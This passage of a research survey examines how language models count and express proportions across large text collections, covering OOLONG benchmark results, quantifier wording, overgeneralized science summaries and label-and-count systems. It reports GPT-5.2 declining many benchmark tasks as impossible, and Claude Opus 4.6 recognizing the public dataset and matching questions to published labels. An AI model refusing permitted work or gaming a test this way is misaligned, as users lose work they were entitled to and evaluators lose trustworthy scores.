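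The guarantee requires only one member of each large enough group to approve a chosen statement, so the others may be left without one. For example, with six people and room for three statements, any two people who agree form a large enough group. Suppose Ana agrees with each of the other five on a different subject, and no one agrees on anything else. One statement that Ana approves then satisfies the guarantee for all five pairs, even if four of the other people approve none of the chosen statements. Guaranteeing every member of every pair a statement they approve would take five statements, but there is room for only three. Aziz and colleagues show that such stronger guarantees are sometimes impossible to meet.

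Justified representation also doesn't guarantee a proportional selection. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length, one for each side, satisfy the rule but suggest an even split. They therefore use balanced justified representation, a stricter version from an earlier paper also called *Generative Social Choice* (2023). Each statement's share of the words must match the share of people it represents, so the majority in this example gets 90 percent of the space. In a 100-word summary of 1,000 opinions, a 25-word statement would need the support of 250 people. This has the earlier problem with proportional space, because 40 people would get only four words.

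In both versions of *Generative Social Choice*, a language model writes new statements instead of choosing among those that people submitted. The model also predicts how much each person would agree with each statement, since nobody has voted on the new ones. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. The mathematical guarantee depends on the predictions, and Boehmer and colleagues prove that it weakens gradually as they get worse. Their system, which uses GPT-4o, did better than four simpler methods on drug reviews and comments from an online deliberation. But predicting agreement resembles the task on which model judges did poorly in DeliberationBank, so an analyst should check a sample of the predictions with real people.

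Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared several selection rules on Americans' opinions about protests. On the more divisive questions, five opinions chosen at random left more than 20 percent of participants with nothing they approved of. Choosing the most popular opinions did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. Rules based on justified representation left far fewer people out, especially when only two or three opinions were selected. When more were selected, a rule that selected for variety sometimes did better. No rule was best on every measure. The researchers had to estimate many approvals because each participant had voted on only a few opinions.

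All of these guarantees cover only groups that reach the size threshold. If a report quotes ten statements from 1,000 people, a group of 99 is not guaranteed a place, and guaranteeing one to every individual would take 1,000 statements. The rules suit a public consultation, where the aim is to hear every sizable group, but they would not help a developer find the one transcript in 1,000 that contains a threat.

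## How accurately models count across many texts

Counting is the clearest test of whether a model gets proportions right, because the correct answer is a known number. A count can be checked without a second model to score the sentiment of each summary, as in the film experiment, or a judge to decide whether a summary reflected an opinion, as in the coverage studies.

The most thorough test of this kind is OOLONG, which Bertsch and colleagues released in November 2025 and later revised to include newer models.

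### How OOLONG works

The first part, OOLONG-synth, draws on ten existing datasets of short texts with known labels. They include text messages labelled as spam or not spam, app reviews labelled as positive or negative, and news items labelled with one of four topics. Because one mislabelled text can make many answers about a collection wrong, the researchers had two models, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, label every text, and dropped the ones that both got wrong. This removed at most 0.635 percent of any dataset. The remaining texts are easy to label one at a time, so the test mainly measures how well models handle many of them at once.

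The researchers build each collection by choosing a random mix of labels and then picking texts to match it, so a model can't guess the answer from how common spam usually is. Each text also gets a user ID and a date. The collections range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. A collection of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,500 app reviews or just over 300 film reviews, which are longer.

The prompt explains the possible labels and gives the number of texts, but the model has to work out each text's label itself. There are three kinds of question:

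- Counting questions ask which label is most or least common, which of two labels is more common, or how many texts have a given label.
- User questions ask, for example, which user wrote the most texts with a given label.
- Timeline questions ask, for example, in which month one label first became more common than another.

The second part, OOLONG-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which friends play the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons. Dice rolls decide much of what happens, and fans have compiled detailed statistics by hand. Models must count the rolls in an episode, calculate what percentage landed on a given number, or identify the most common spell. The inputs range from one episode (about 55,000 tokens) to 24 episodes (about 1.3 million).

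These transcripts are much messier than a list of reviews. In one scene, a player takes back a roll and rolls again, and the two rolls should count as one. The models probably hadn't memorized the statistics. When the researchers asked three models 100 questions without the transcripts, the best run got six right.

### Counting gets worse as collections grow

Scores on OOLONG-synth run from 0 to 100:

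| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 64.6 | 40.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to score above 50 at 128,000 tokens, although nearly all the models accept at least 200,000. Scores also fell on the game transcripts when the input grew from one episode to three, from 64.7 to 54.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 58.7 to 36.5 for GPT-5.

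A model can get a total wrong by mislabelling texts or by adding up the labels incorrectly. To separate the two, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the correct label alongside each text and asked the same questions. Scores rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points. The gain did not consistently grow with input length, though it should have if small labelling errors were accumulating. It was also no larger for GPT-5-nano than for the more capable GPT-5. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is finding the relevant texts and aggregating them. Explaining the game's terms to the models also helped little on the transcripts, adding 3.5 points for GPT-5 and 2.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.

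This fits Aghaebe and colleagues' argument that summaries of conflicting opinions go wrong when the opinions are combined, and extends it to much larger collections. But Bertsch and colleagues chose texts that are easy to label. Whether an assistant misled a user is harder to judge than whether a text message is spam, so labelling errors could matter far more for judgments of that kind.

### Refusals and unfinished answers

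Many of the lost points come from questions that a model never answered. GPT-5.2 often replied that the task was impossible or impractical. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83 percent of the questions and got 44.5 percent of those right, while GPT-5.2 attempted 32 percent and got 52.8 percent of those right. The overall rates are

GPT-5: 0.83 × 44.5 ≈ 36.9 percent correct

GPT-5.2: 0.32 × 52.8 ≈ 16.9 percent correct

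GPT-5 looks more than twice as good as GPT-5.2, but it also gave wrong answers to about 46 percent of all questions, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5.2. An analyst who gets a refusal can try another method, but can't tell a wrong count from a right one just by looking at it. GPT-5.2 may therefore be safer for someone who would act on the number. However, its higher accuracy on the questions it attempted may only mean that it skipped the hard ones.

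Other models often reached their output limit before answering. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first, and these count toward the limit. Labelling 2,500 reviews in writing, at 30 tokens each, would take 75,000 tokens before the counting began. On inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro hit its limit on 64 percent of questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 45 percent. These questions scored zero, so Gemini 3 Pro could not have scored above 55 even with perfect answers to the rest. On inputs of 512,000 tokens, it hit the limit on only 11.8 percent of questions, and the researchers don't know why. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than random guessing, largely because it often ran out of tokens before giving an answer.

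High reasoning effort helped GPT-5-nano on short collections, but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens and gave slightly worse results than low effort at 256,000. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that more effort encourages a model to list a label for every text, which works only if there is enough room for the list.

### Scores for newer models

*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest one-pass score, for GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 OOLONG-synth questions at 128,000 tokens. The model got 64 percent right when it read the collection directly, and 70 to 86 percent with various systems that let it search the text, split it up or run code. With only 50 questions, the margin of error on the 64 percent is about 13 points either way, so the model is probably better at this than GPT-5, but not clearly better than Gemini 3 Pro.

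Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort on collections of six lengths. The model's score fell from 71.8 at 10,000 tokens to 60.0 at 40,000 and 47.9 at 320,000, while random guessing would have scored 22.6, 18.4 and 16.1 at those lengths. Each score is based on 30 newly generated questions, so small differences between neighboring lengths are unreliable.

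Published scores often come from different parts of the benchmark, so they can be hard to compare. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists a score of 59.2 for GPT-5 given the full text, well above the 46.4 that Bertsch and colleagues found at 128,000 tokens. But the 59.2 covers inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with an average of 629,000, and its questions come from the two datasets that Bertsch and colleagues set aside for development, not the eight in the main test.

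| Study | Model | Questions | Input length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertsch and colleagues | GPT-5 | 400, from eight datasets | 128,000 | 46.4 |
| Bertsch and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 400, from eight datasets | 128,000 | 62.4 |
| *Recursive Agent Harnesses* | GPT-5 | 199, from two other datasets | 1,000 to 4 million | 59.2 |
| Sandlund | GPT-5.4 | 30, newly generated | 160,000 | 55.6 |
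| Pham and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 | 128,000 | 64 |

The scoring may also differ. Pham and colleagues' OOLONG percentages all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 50, which suggests they gave no partial credit. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses an even narrower selection, 50 questions from a single dataset at 262,144 tokens.

GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 do not seem to have one-pass OOLONG scores yet. They may well do better than earlier models, since finding items in long inputs has become much easier for models. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that this model scored 100 percent on OpenAI's test of retrieving one of eight similar items from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens of text. But retrieval scores are a poor guide to how accurately a model counts. GPT-5.2 also did very well on OpenAI's test, yet it did much worse than GPT-5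 on OOLONG. GPT-5.4 scored 95.4 percent at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens on RULER, a benchmark that mostly tests retrieval, while its OOLONG score fell by a third.

### Exact counts and rough proportions

Readers of a summary seldom need an exact count. If 500 of 2,500 reviews mention a fault, a model that finds 480 is accurate enough for almost any purpose, since it puts the share at 19.2 percent instead of 20. OOLONG gives this answer almost nothing. It scores a numerical answer as

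score = 0.75^|error|

where the error is the difference between the model's count and the true one. An error of 1 scores 0.75, an error of 5 scores 0.24, and an error of 20 scores about 0.003.

This rule also makes long collections look harder than they are, because a model's score on these questions would fall as the collection grew even if it estimated proportions just as accurately. A model whose counts are always 5 percent too low scores 0.75 when the true count is 20, 0.06 when it is 200, and almost zero when it is 2,000.

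In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how small errors add up by asking open models to count up to 20 records scattered through unrelated text. When the models had to answer immediately, their median accuracy in a 1,000-token passage fell from 100 percent for 3 records to 30 percent for 10 and zero for 20. Letting the models reason first raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all record counts and passage lengths.

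The difference was also visible inside the models. When a model answered immediately, its attention spread over all the records, and its internal representations of neighboring counts overlapped. When it reasoned first, it listed the records, and its attention moved from one to the next. In Qwen3-8B, a simple classifier could read the running count from the model's internal state 98 percent of the time with reasoning, compared with 46 percent without it.

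Listing still fails on large collections if the model must get every step right. If it misses each record independently with probability γ, the chance of an exact count of N records is

(1 − γ)^N

With γ at 1 percent and N at 500, this is only 0.7 percent. But the average count would be 495, which is just 1 percent too low. Because each missed record multiplies the OOLONG score by 0.75, the average score would be

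(1 − 0.25γ)^N = 0.9975^500 ≈ 0.29

So a model could score 29 out of 100 on such a question even if its count was nearly perfect. If it was equally likely to miss a text whatever the label, the shares it reported would be right on average, even though every count was slightly low.

Other counting errors are more harmful. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of letter a's separated by commas. Apart from a few slips, a typical model counted exactly up to some limit and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items, the highest was 627, and Claude Fable 5's was 317. Beyond their limits, models often guessed a round number or gave an answer that was off by a round amount. In one scan of Gemini 3.7 Flash, 32 of the 47 errors past its limit were exactly 100 too low, which would be a quarter of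 the total for a row of 400 items.

Reasoning didn't raise the median limit in that experiment, though it used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Identical items are unusually hard to count because a model that has written "200 so far" can't find its place in the row. Reviews differ, so a model can list them and keep its place. The limits therefore don't directly apply to collections of reviews, but they show that a model's count can be far off.

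Questions about the most common label are closer to summarization, because a rough sense of the proportions is usually enough to answer them. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) gave three Claude models OOLONG questions about the most or least common label, at lengths from 8,000 to 131,000 tokens. Arjmandi then removed three quarters of the input and scored the answers against the remaining texts. Accuracy changed by at most 5.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The models had at most 128 tokens for each answer, so they could not list the texts and had to rely on something like an overall impression.

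This suggests that a model doesn't get much worse at identifying the most common label as a collection grows fourfold. Arjmandi reports the changes in accuracy but not its level, so we can't tell how good the model is at this. The task is also easy. In 73 percent of cases, removing three quarters of the input left the correct answer unchanged, so a model that skipped most of the collection could often still have answered correctly. As with the sentiment check in *OpinioRAG*, a model can also answer correctly without distinguishing a narrow majority from a large one.

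OOLONG's timeline questions were consistently the hardest, and they demand more than most summaries do. Few people who ask for a summary want to know, for example, in which month complaints first outnumbered praise. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano was more than four times as large on questions answered with a date as on questions answered with a label. A model with a low overall score can therefore be much better at identifying which labels are common than that score suggests.

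A fairer test for this purpose would have models estimate what share of the texts has each label, and would measure the error in percentage points. The count of 480 in the earlier example would then be 0.8 points off. Bertsch and colleagues say OOLONG's closest ancestor is an older task of this kind, estimating what percentage of a product's Amazon reviews are positive. They have also released many of the models' answers, so anyone could convert each count to a percentage of its collection and rescore it. Refusals and unfinished answers would have to be counted separately, because they contain no number to compare.

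## How summaries put frequency into words

Suppose a model has read the 1,000 customer-service transcripts and registered, at least roughly, that 8 percent contain small errors. Its summary can express this frequency with a quantifier such as "some", a generic statement such as "the assistant makes small errors", or a number.

### Quantifiers

By the standard definition in linguistics, "some transcripts contain errors" is true if at least one does, even if all of them do. Readers take it to mean "not all" because they assume a writer who meant "all" would have written "all". "Many" is looser still, because it means more than a threshold that depends on what people expect in the context. Eighty errors might be many for a bank and few for a free chatbot.

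People's interpretations of different quantifiers overlap a good deal. *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (2023) asked 25 people what percentages various quantifiers stand for. "Few", "some" and "most" each covered a wide range, and "some" was closer to "few" than to "most".

Models may use words like "most" for different proportions than people do. Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed 240 people and five models images of 100 shapes, a mixture of black squares and white circles. Each had to complete a sentence about the squares with "a few", "some", "many" or "most", and also estimate their proportion. People's use of "most" peaked at 91 to 100 percent. For the two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, it peaked between 51 and 70 percent. Both estimated the proportions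 well, so they differed from people mainly in their choice of words. The human figure may be somewhat inflated because "nearly all" wasn't an option, and counting shapes is very different from summarizing reviews. But if models use "most" the same way when summarizing text, they could write "most customers complained" when 55 percent did, and readers could assume a much higher share.

Models seem to have less trouble with words for probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models mostly rank words such as "likely" and "unlikely" as people do. When asked to translate from words to numbers and back, most models were consistent, but a few did no better than chance, which would matter if one model's summary became another's input.

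### Generic statements

A generic describes a category without giving a quantity, as in "users complain about the fees". In experiments with invented animals, people who read that "lorches have purple feathers" took it to mean that nearly all lorches do. But they also accepted such sentences as true when only 10 or 30 percent of the animals had the feature. A writer can therefore use a generic in good faith to describe a minority, and the reader will think it applies to almost everyone.

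Frightening features might make this worse. "Mosquitos carry the West Nile virus" sounds fine, although only about 1 percent do, while "Canadians are right-handed" sounds odd, although about 80 percent are. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of danger by showing students how common a feature was in two groups of invented aliens and asking whether a generic about one group was justified. Among the 175 students in the main analysis, prevalence had by far the largest effect, with the average rating rising by 1.15 points from low to intermediate prevalence. Danger made a significant difference only at intermediate prevalence, where it added 0.14 points.

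That is mildly reassuring, because people who know that the assistant threatened a user in one of 1,000 conversations would probably reject the sentence "the assistant threatens users". But those students saw the figures, and someone who reads only the summary has no figures to check the generic against.

### Overgeneralized science

The largest study of this problem in model summaries covers scientific papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were of abstracts from 100 medical papers and 100 papers in general science or psychology journals, and the other 600 were of full medical articles.

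The researchers classed a conclusion as generalized if it stated the result as a generic, put it in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the period and the comparison.

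Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. The summaries contained them far more often:

| Model | Plain request (%) | Told to work step by step (%) | Told to avoid inaccuracies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Across the whole study, it raised the odds of one by a factor of 1.9. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. Lowering the setting for output randomness from 0.7 to zero cut the odds by 76 percent.

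For the full articles, the human benchmark was *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for clinicians. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

An odds ratio can mislead as badly as the word "most" if readers mistake it for a ratio of shares. The study describes Llama 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalized conclusion, but 39 is a ratio of odds. The odds are the share of texts with such a conclusion divided by the share without. Among the medical texts, 20 percent of the abstracts and at most 93 percent of the summaries had such a conclusion, so the summaries' share was less than five times as large.

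Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 percent of cases. The 73 percent figure comes from one model given one prompt, and the study measured whether conclusions were broader than those in the original, not whether they were wrong.

### Whether broader wording is a mistake

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that many of these changes are ordinary interpretation. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as an overgeneralization in the study, yet most readers would draw the same inference. Grawitch also argues that abstracts are an unusually cautious baseline, since researchers generalize more freely in their discussion sections, and that people want summaries to help them make sense of the findings.

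This is a good objection to treating all three kinds of change as errors, but the claim about abstracts is doubtful. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model judged how strongly different parts of a paper stated its main result. In some fields, it usually judged the abstract to be stronger than the discussion. The study used one model and one publisher's journals, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

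Readers also disagree about what a generic implies. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate how widely various findings applied. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics more narrowly than laypeople did, while ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 read them more broadly. When asked for the best way to report a typical result, 6 percent of people chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", compared with 52 percent of ChatGPT-5's responses. Most people and DeepSeek preferred "this study suggests". Wording that an expert would interpret correctly may therefore still mislead a layperson.

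In a summary of many reviews or transcripts, the change of tense hardly matters, but the loss of the quantity does, because a reader cannot infer 8 percent from "the assistant makes small errors".

It is unclear how much newer models overgeneralize. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on the text of the study itself with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models didn't reliably overgeneralize. This was an informal check on a single paper, and no one seems to have repeated the full experiment with current models.

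### Right judgment, wrong wording

Current models have a closely related problem. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted conference papers, which the models could not see, so the right answer was no. GPT-6 Astra was right 98 percent of the time when it had to answer yes or no, but its ordinary answers plainly described the question as open only 8 percent of the time. More often, it described the question as open but implied that related work had mostly answered it. The gap between these two rates was smaller for five other systems, though still at least 30 percentage points, and across 22 models the more capable ones tended to have larger gaps.

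A single text could cause much of the hedging. In a separate set of open questions, Zyskind replaced the most closely related of four papers with one that only shared the topic. The share of hedged answers fell from 61 to 33 percent, while the models' separate judgments changed little. If transcripts have a similar effect, one striking case could affect the wording of a summary even when the model has judged the whole collection correctly.

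Telling the models to state their judgment first helped only a little, because the rest of the answer still made it unclear. Having code assemble the answer from the model's yes-or-no judgment and its separate checks of the cited papers worked much better, raising Astra's rate of plain statements from 8 to 95 percent. The scoring was strict, though, and other models given the hedged answers usually still identified the question as open.

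### Describing a range of answers

*Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model can describe in a sentence or two the range of answers it might give to a question, such as "probably Paris, but possibly Marseille". This is a small-scale version of summarizing a collection, with the model's possible answers as the texts.

Their measure, SelfReflect, tests whether a summary is as informative as the answers themselves:

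1. Sample 50 answers to a question, and write a summary of the possible answers.
2. Sample a new answer and hide one word in it.
3. Have a second model predict the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers.
4. Measure the distance between the two predictions, and average it over many words, answers and questions.

Each prediction is a set of probabilities. Suppose that after reading the 50 answers, the second model gives Paris 75 percent, Marseille 15 and Toulouse 10. After reading the summary "It's Paris", it gives them 95, 3 and 2. The distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one prediction into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. If any two different words are one unit apart, the distance here is 0.20. A perfect summary would have a distance of 0. The distance therefore grows when a summary gets the proportions wrong,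 as well as when it leaves an answer out.

SelfReflect detects differences that an ordinary model judge misses. Kirchhof and colleagues compared summaries that ranked the possibilities ("most likely A, but it could also be B") with ones that only listed them ("A or B"). SelfReflect scored the ranked version higher 74 percent of the time, while the ordinary judge did so only 34 percent of the time. An evaluation that relies on such a judge could easily overlook a summary that leaves out how likely each possibility is. However, the judge was better than SelfReflect at ranking individual summaries that gave exact percentages for multiple-choice answers.

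The researchers then compared ways of producing the summary, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The scores below are distances multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better:

| Model | One ordinary answer | Asked to summarize its possible answers | Shown 20 of its sampled answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 96 |
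| QwQ 32B | 96 | 105 | 90 |

Asking these models directly to summarize their possible answers worked worse than taking a single answer and ignoring the alternatives. Reasoning didn't solve the problem. When Qwen2.5 72B reasoned through the possibilities, it mentioned several answers for 36 percent of questions even though its samples all agreed. The models did better when given sampled answers to summarize. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B scored 88, about the same as people who summarized the samples (90). Extra length doesn't explain the improvement, since the summaries written after reasoning were even longer and scored worse.

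These models could describe proportions reasonably well when the prompt contained a small amount of evidence, but not when they relied on whatever general sense they had of their own answers. A one-pass summary of thousands of texts falls between these two cases, because the evidence is in the prompt but the model may not have counted it accurately. Showing the model a small random sample would be closer to the first case, but would help only with common attributes. A sample of 20 transcripts from the customer-service collection would include none of the 80 with small errors about 19 percent of the time, and would miss the one threat 98 percent of the time.

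### Checking the words against counts

Summarizers were known to have trouble with frequency words before today's models. *Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews* (2021) reports in its error analysis that human summaries of product reviews sometimes contain phrases such as "some users" and "a few customers", and that its summarizer struggled to use them accurately, especially for complaints from a small number of users. The summarizer had often not seen the relevant reviews in training, so it learned to continue plausibly from the words it had already written.

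Later researchers mostly replaced the words with counts. In *Prompted Aspect Key Point Analysis for Quantitative Review Summarization*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues report that earlier systems that wrote the main points of reviews in their own words often gave inaccurate quantities. Their system lists each main point with its prevalence. The group's *QQSUM* (2025) does this for questions about products, and *ARQUSUMM* (2026) does it for arguments in online conversations. Both score a summary partly on whether its quantities are accurate.

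No one seems to have checked systematically whether current models use "most", "many" and "some" in line with the true counts when they summarize. This would be simple with a labelled collection. Researchers could find every summary sentence with one of these words, look up the true share, and compare it with the share that readers infer.

For the small errors in the customer-service transcripts, the choice of words would make a large difference even if the model had counted perfectly:

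- "The assistant makes small errors." A reader would probably take this as a description of how the assistant normally behaves, and might expect errors in most conversations.
- "The assistant made small errors in some conversations." This suggests a minority, but a reader can't tell whether it means 2 percent or 30.
- "The assistant made small errors in 80 of 1,000 conversations." A reader learns that the share is 8 percent. If the transcripts are typical, a company that handles 50,000 conversations a month can expect errors in about 4,000 of them.

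## Labelling each text and counting in code

With label-and-count, the number exists before anyone writes the summary. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Define the categories.** The analyst reads a random sample of texts and writes a rule for each attribute, including borderline cases. For the customer-service transcripts, a wrong total on a bill might count as a small error and a spelling mistake might not.
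2. **Label each text separately.** A model judge receives one text and the rules, and returns labels in a fixed format, such as yes or no for each attribute.
3. **Check a sample.** People label some of the texts without seeing the judge's labels, and the analyst compares the two.
4. **Add up the labels in code.**
5. **Write from the table.** A model receives the table of counts, perhaps with a few examples that code picked at random from each category, and turns it into prose.

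Bertsch and colleagues used this method to find out why DeepSeek-R1 did so badly on OOLONG, their test of counting across many texts. They read some of the model's reasoning traces (the steps it writes out before answering) and agreed on a list of problems to look for. GPT-5.6 Luna then answered yes-or-no questions about 2,400 randomly chosen traces. By Luna's labels, 56.3 percent of the traces contained no answer, 75.7 percent ended mid-sentence, and 26.6 percent contained debate about whether the task was impossible. At least 19.4 percent must therefore have contained an answer but still ended mid-sentence, which fits the researchers' remark that models sometimes ran out of room while double-checking an answer.

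Human labels for a small subset of the traces matched the model's labels 85 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the question. Each disagreement changes the count by one text, so the share can be off by at most 4 percentage points at 96 percent agreement and 15 points at 85 percent. The actual error is probably smaller, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Bertsch and colleagues don't report which question had the lowest agreement. In the worst case, the true figure could be anywhere from 11.6 to 41.6 percent instead of 26.6 percent, even before allowing for the small size of the subset. Their main finding would still hold, because at least 41 percent of the traces would lack an answer.

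### What the procedure fixes and what it doesn't

Each text has its own prompt, so its position in the collection can't affect its label. Label-and-count therefore passes the order test by design, because shuffling the texts doesn't change the total, apart from random variation in the judge's answers. Code can count the labels without making mistakes after 300 items or reaching an output limit, and the collection can be far larger than the context window. Some of these advantages shrink if the analyst saves money by putting 50 texts in each prompt, since a text's position within its batch could then affect its label.

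Counting labels in code also removes most of the extra weight of vivid texts. A complaint about a charger that failed during a birthday party adds one to the total, as does a complaint that only says the charger stopped working. The judge might still recognize vivid complaints more reliably. If it caught 98 percent of them and 80 percent of the plain ones, a vivid complaint would count for about 1.2 times as much, whereas nothing limits that ratio in a one-pass summary.

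The choice of categories matters more with this method. If the analyst lists billing errors and refusals but not threats, the one threat in 1,000 transcripts is hidden under "other", whereas a one-pass summary would probably have mentioned it. To catch such cases, the judge can write a short note about anything serious that fits no category, and the analyst can then add a category and label the whole collection again. Some tools, such as Anthropic's Clio, have a model propose the categories. The counts also depend on how each category is defined. A strict rule for "small error" might give 4 percent and a lenient one 8 percent, and both figures look equally exact.

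Labelling texts one at a time also fails when the meaning depends on several of them. In OOLONG's game transcripts, players may discuss one spell for many turns, or bring it up again much later, and a judge that sees only short pieces could count it several times. Similarly, a customer who contacts the assistant three times about one wrong bill produces three transcripts about a single problem, and a complaint on Thursday may be the only sign that the assistant's advice on Monday was bad. Grouping the transcripts by customer before labelling them would help with both of these customer service problems.

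A model can still turn "8 percent" in the table into "often" in the summary. Code can prevent this by inserting the figures into the sentences.

### Systems that divide the input themselves

Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that labelling each text and adding up the results could, in theory, solve the part of OOLONG built from short, independent texts. They test models on the whole input anyway because people rarely break up a task before giving it to a chatbot. Several groups have since built systems that break up the task for the user.

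*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores the collection as a variable in a Python environment instead of putting it in the model's prompt. The system gives the model only basic facts about the collection, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes code that cuts the text into pieces and calls a language model on each one. The code stores the answers in variables and can add them up, so the main model never has to read the whole collection.

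One test used 50 OOLONG questions about a single dataset, in which each text is a short question of one of six types. At 131,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 44.0 when it read the input directly and 56.0 as a recursive language model, using code to divide the input and GPT-5-mini to read the pieces. It scored 36.0 when it could write code but not call another model, since code alone can sort the questions by type only with crude rules, such as looking for keywords. Qwen3-Coder scored 36.0 when it read the input directly and 48.0 as a recursive language model. Its score fell to 26.0 when the models reading the pieces could divide them further, because it often made errors in its code.

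Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, doubt that the extra model calls are the main factor. In their runs of the same test, GPT-5 scored 53.0 with those calls and 50.5 without them. Their own method makes eight attempts at each question and finds the most common answer. It then picks one of the attempts that gave that answer, based on the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. This raised the score to 65.5. With 50 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 14 points, so neither study settles how much the calls help.

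*LCM* (Lossless Context Management; Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) leaves less to the model and uses label-and-count without the human check. The main model writes one instruction and specifies the format of the labels. Ordinary software then sends each text to a model separately, retries if the format is wrong, and saves the results to a file. Finally, the main model writes a script to count the results.

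Volt, their company's coding agent, averaged 74.8 on questions about the same dataset, with inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 70.3. Both used Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged about 45.6 on its own and scored below 20 on the longest inputs. Volt scored slightly lower than Claude Code at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and higher at every longer length.

Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized the public dataset, which complicates these scores. In one run, it reported that it had matched all 3,182 questions to their published labels. Ehrlich and Blackman excluded every task where the reasoning showed signs of such recognition, but they had no reasoning traces for Opus 4.6 by itself, so they couldn't apply the same exclusions to that baseline. Without the exclusions, Volt's lead was only 74.3 to 72.0.

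A coding agent can also count without reading most of the texts. In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's agent Codex the collection as a file. One question was which user had written the most contradictions among 1,772 pairs of sentences. Codex wrote a script that labelled a pair as a contradiction if the second sentence contained "no", "not" or "never". Codex then added more rules after looking at the results. Such a rule would wrongly flag "The hotel is near the station" followed by "The hotel is not far from the station". The code counts these labels correctly, but many of them may be wrong.

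Codex nevertheless scored 71.8 with GPT-5, compared with 59.2 for GPT-5 reading the full text and 64.4 for a recursive language model. It cost $0.19 per question, while reading the full text cost $1.42. In the full-text runs, GPT-5 read inputs above 200,000 tokens in overlapping sections and then combined its answers, so 59.2 isn't purely a one-pass score.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (June 2026) replaces the keyword rules with agents that read the texts. A main agent writes a script that hands out the texts, singly or in groups, to other agents, which can also reason and run code. This method scored 81.4 with GPT-5 and 89.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

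| System | Model | Input length in tokens | Score for direct reading | Score for the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
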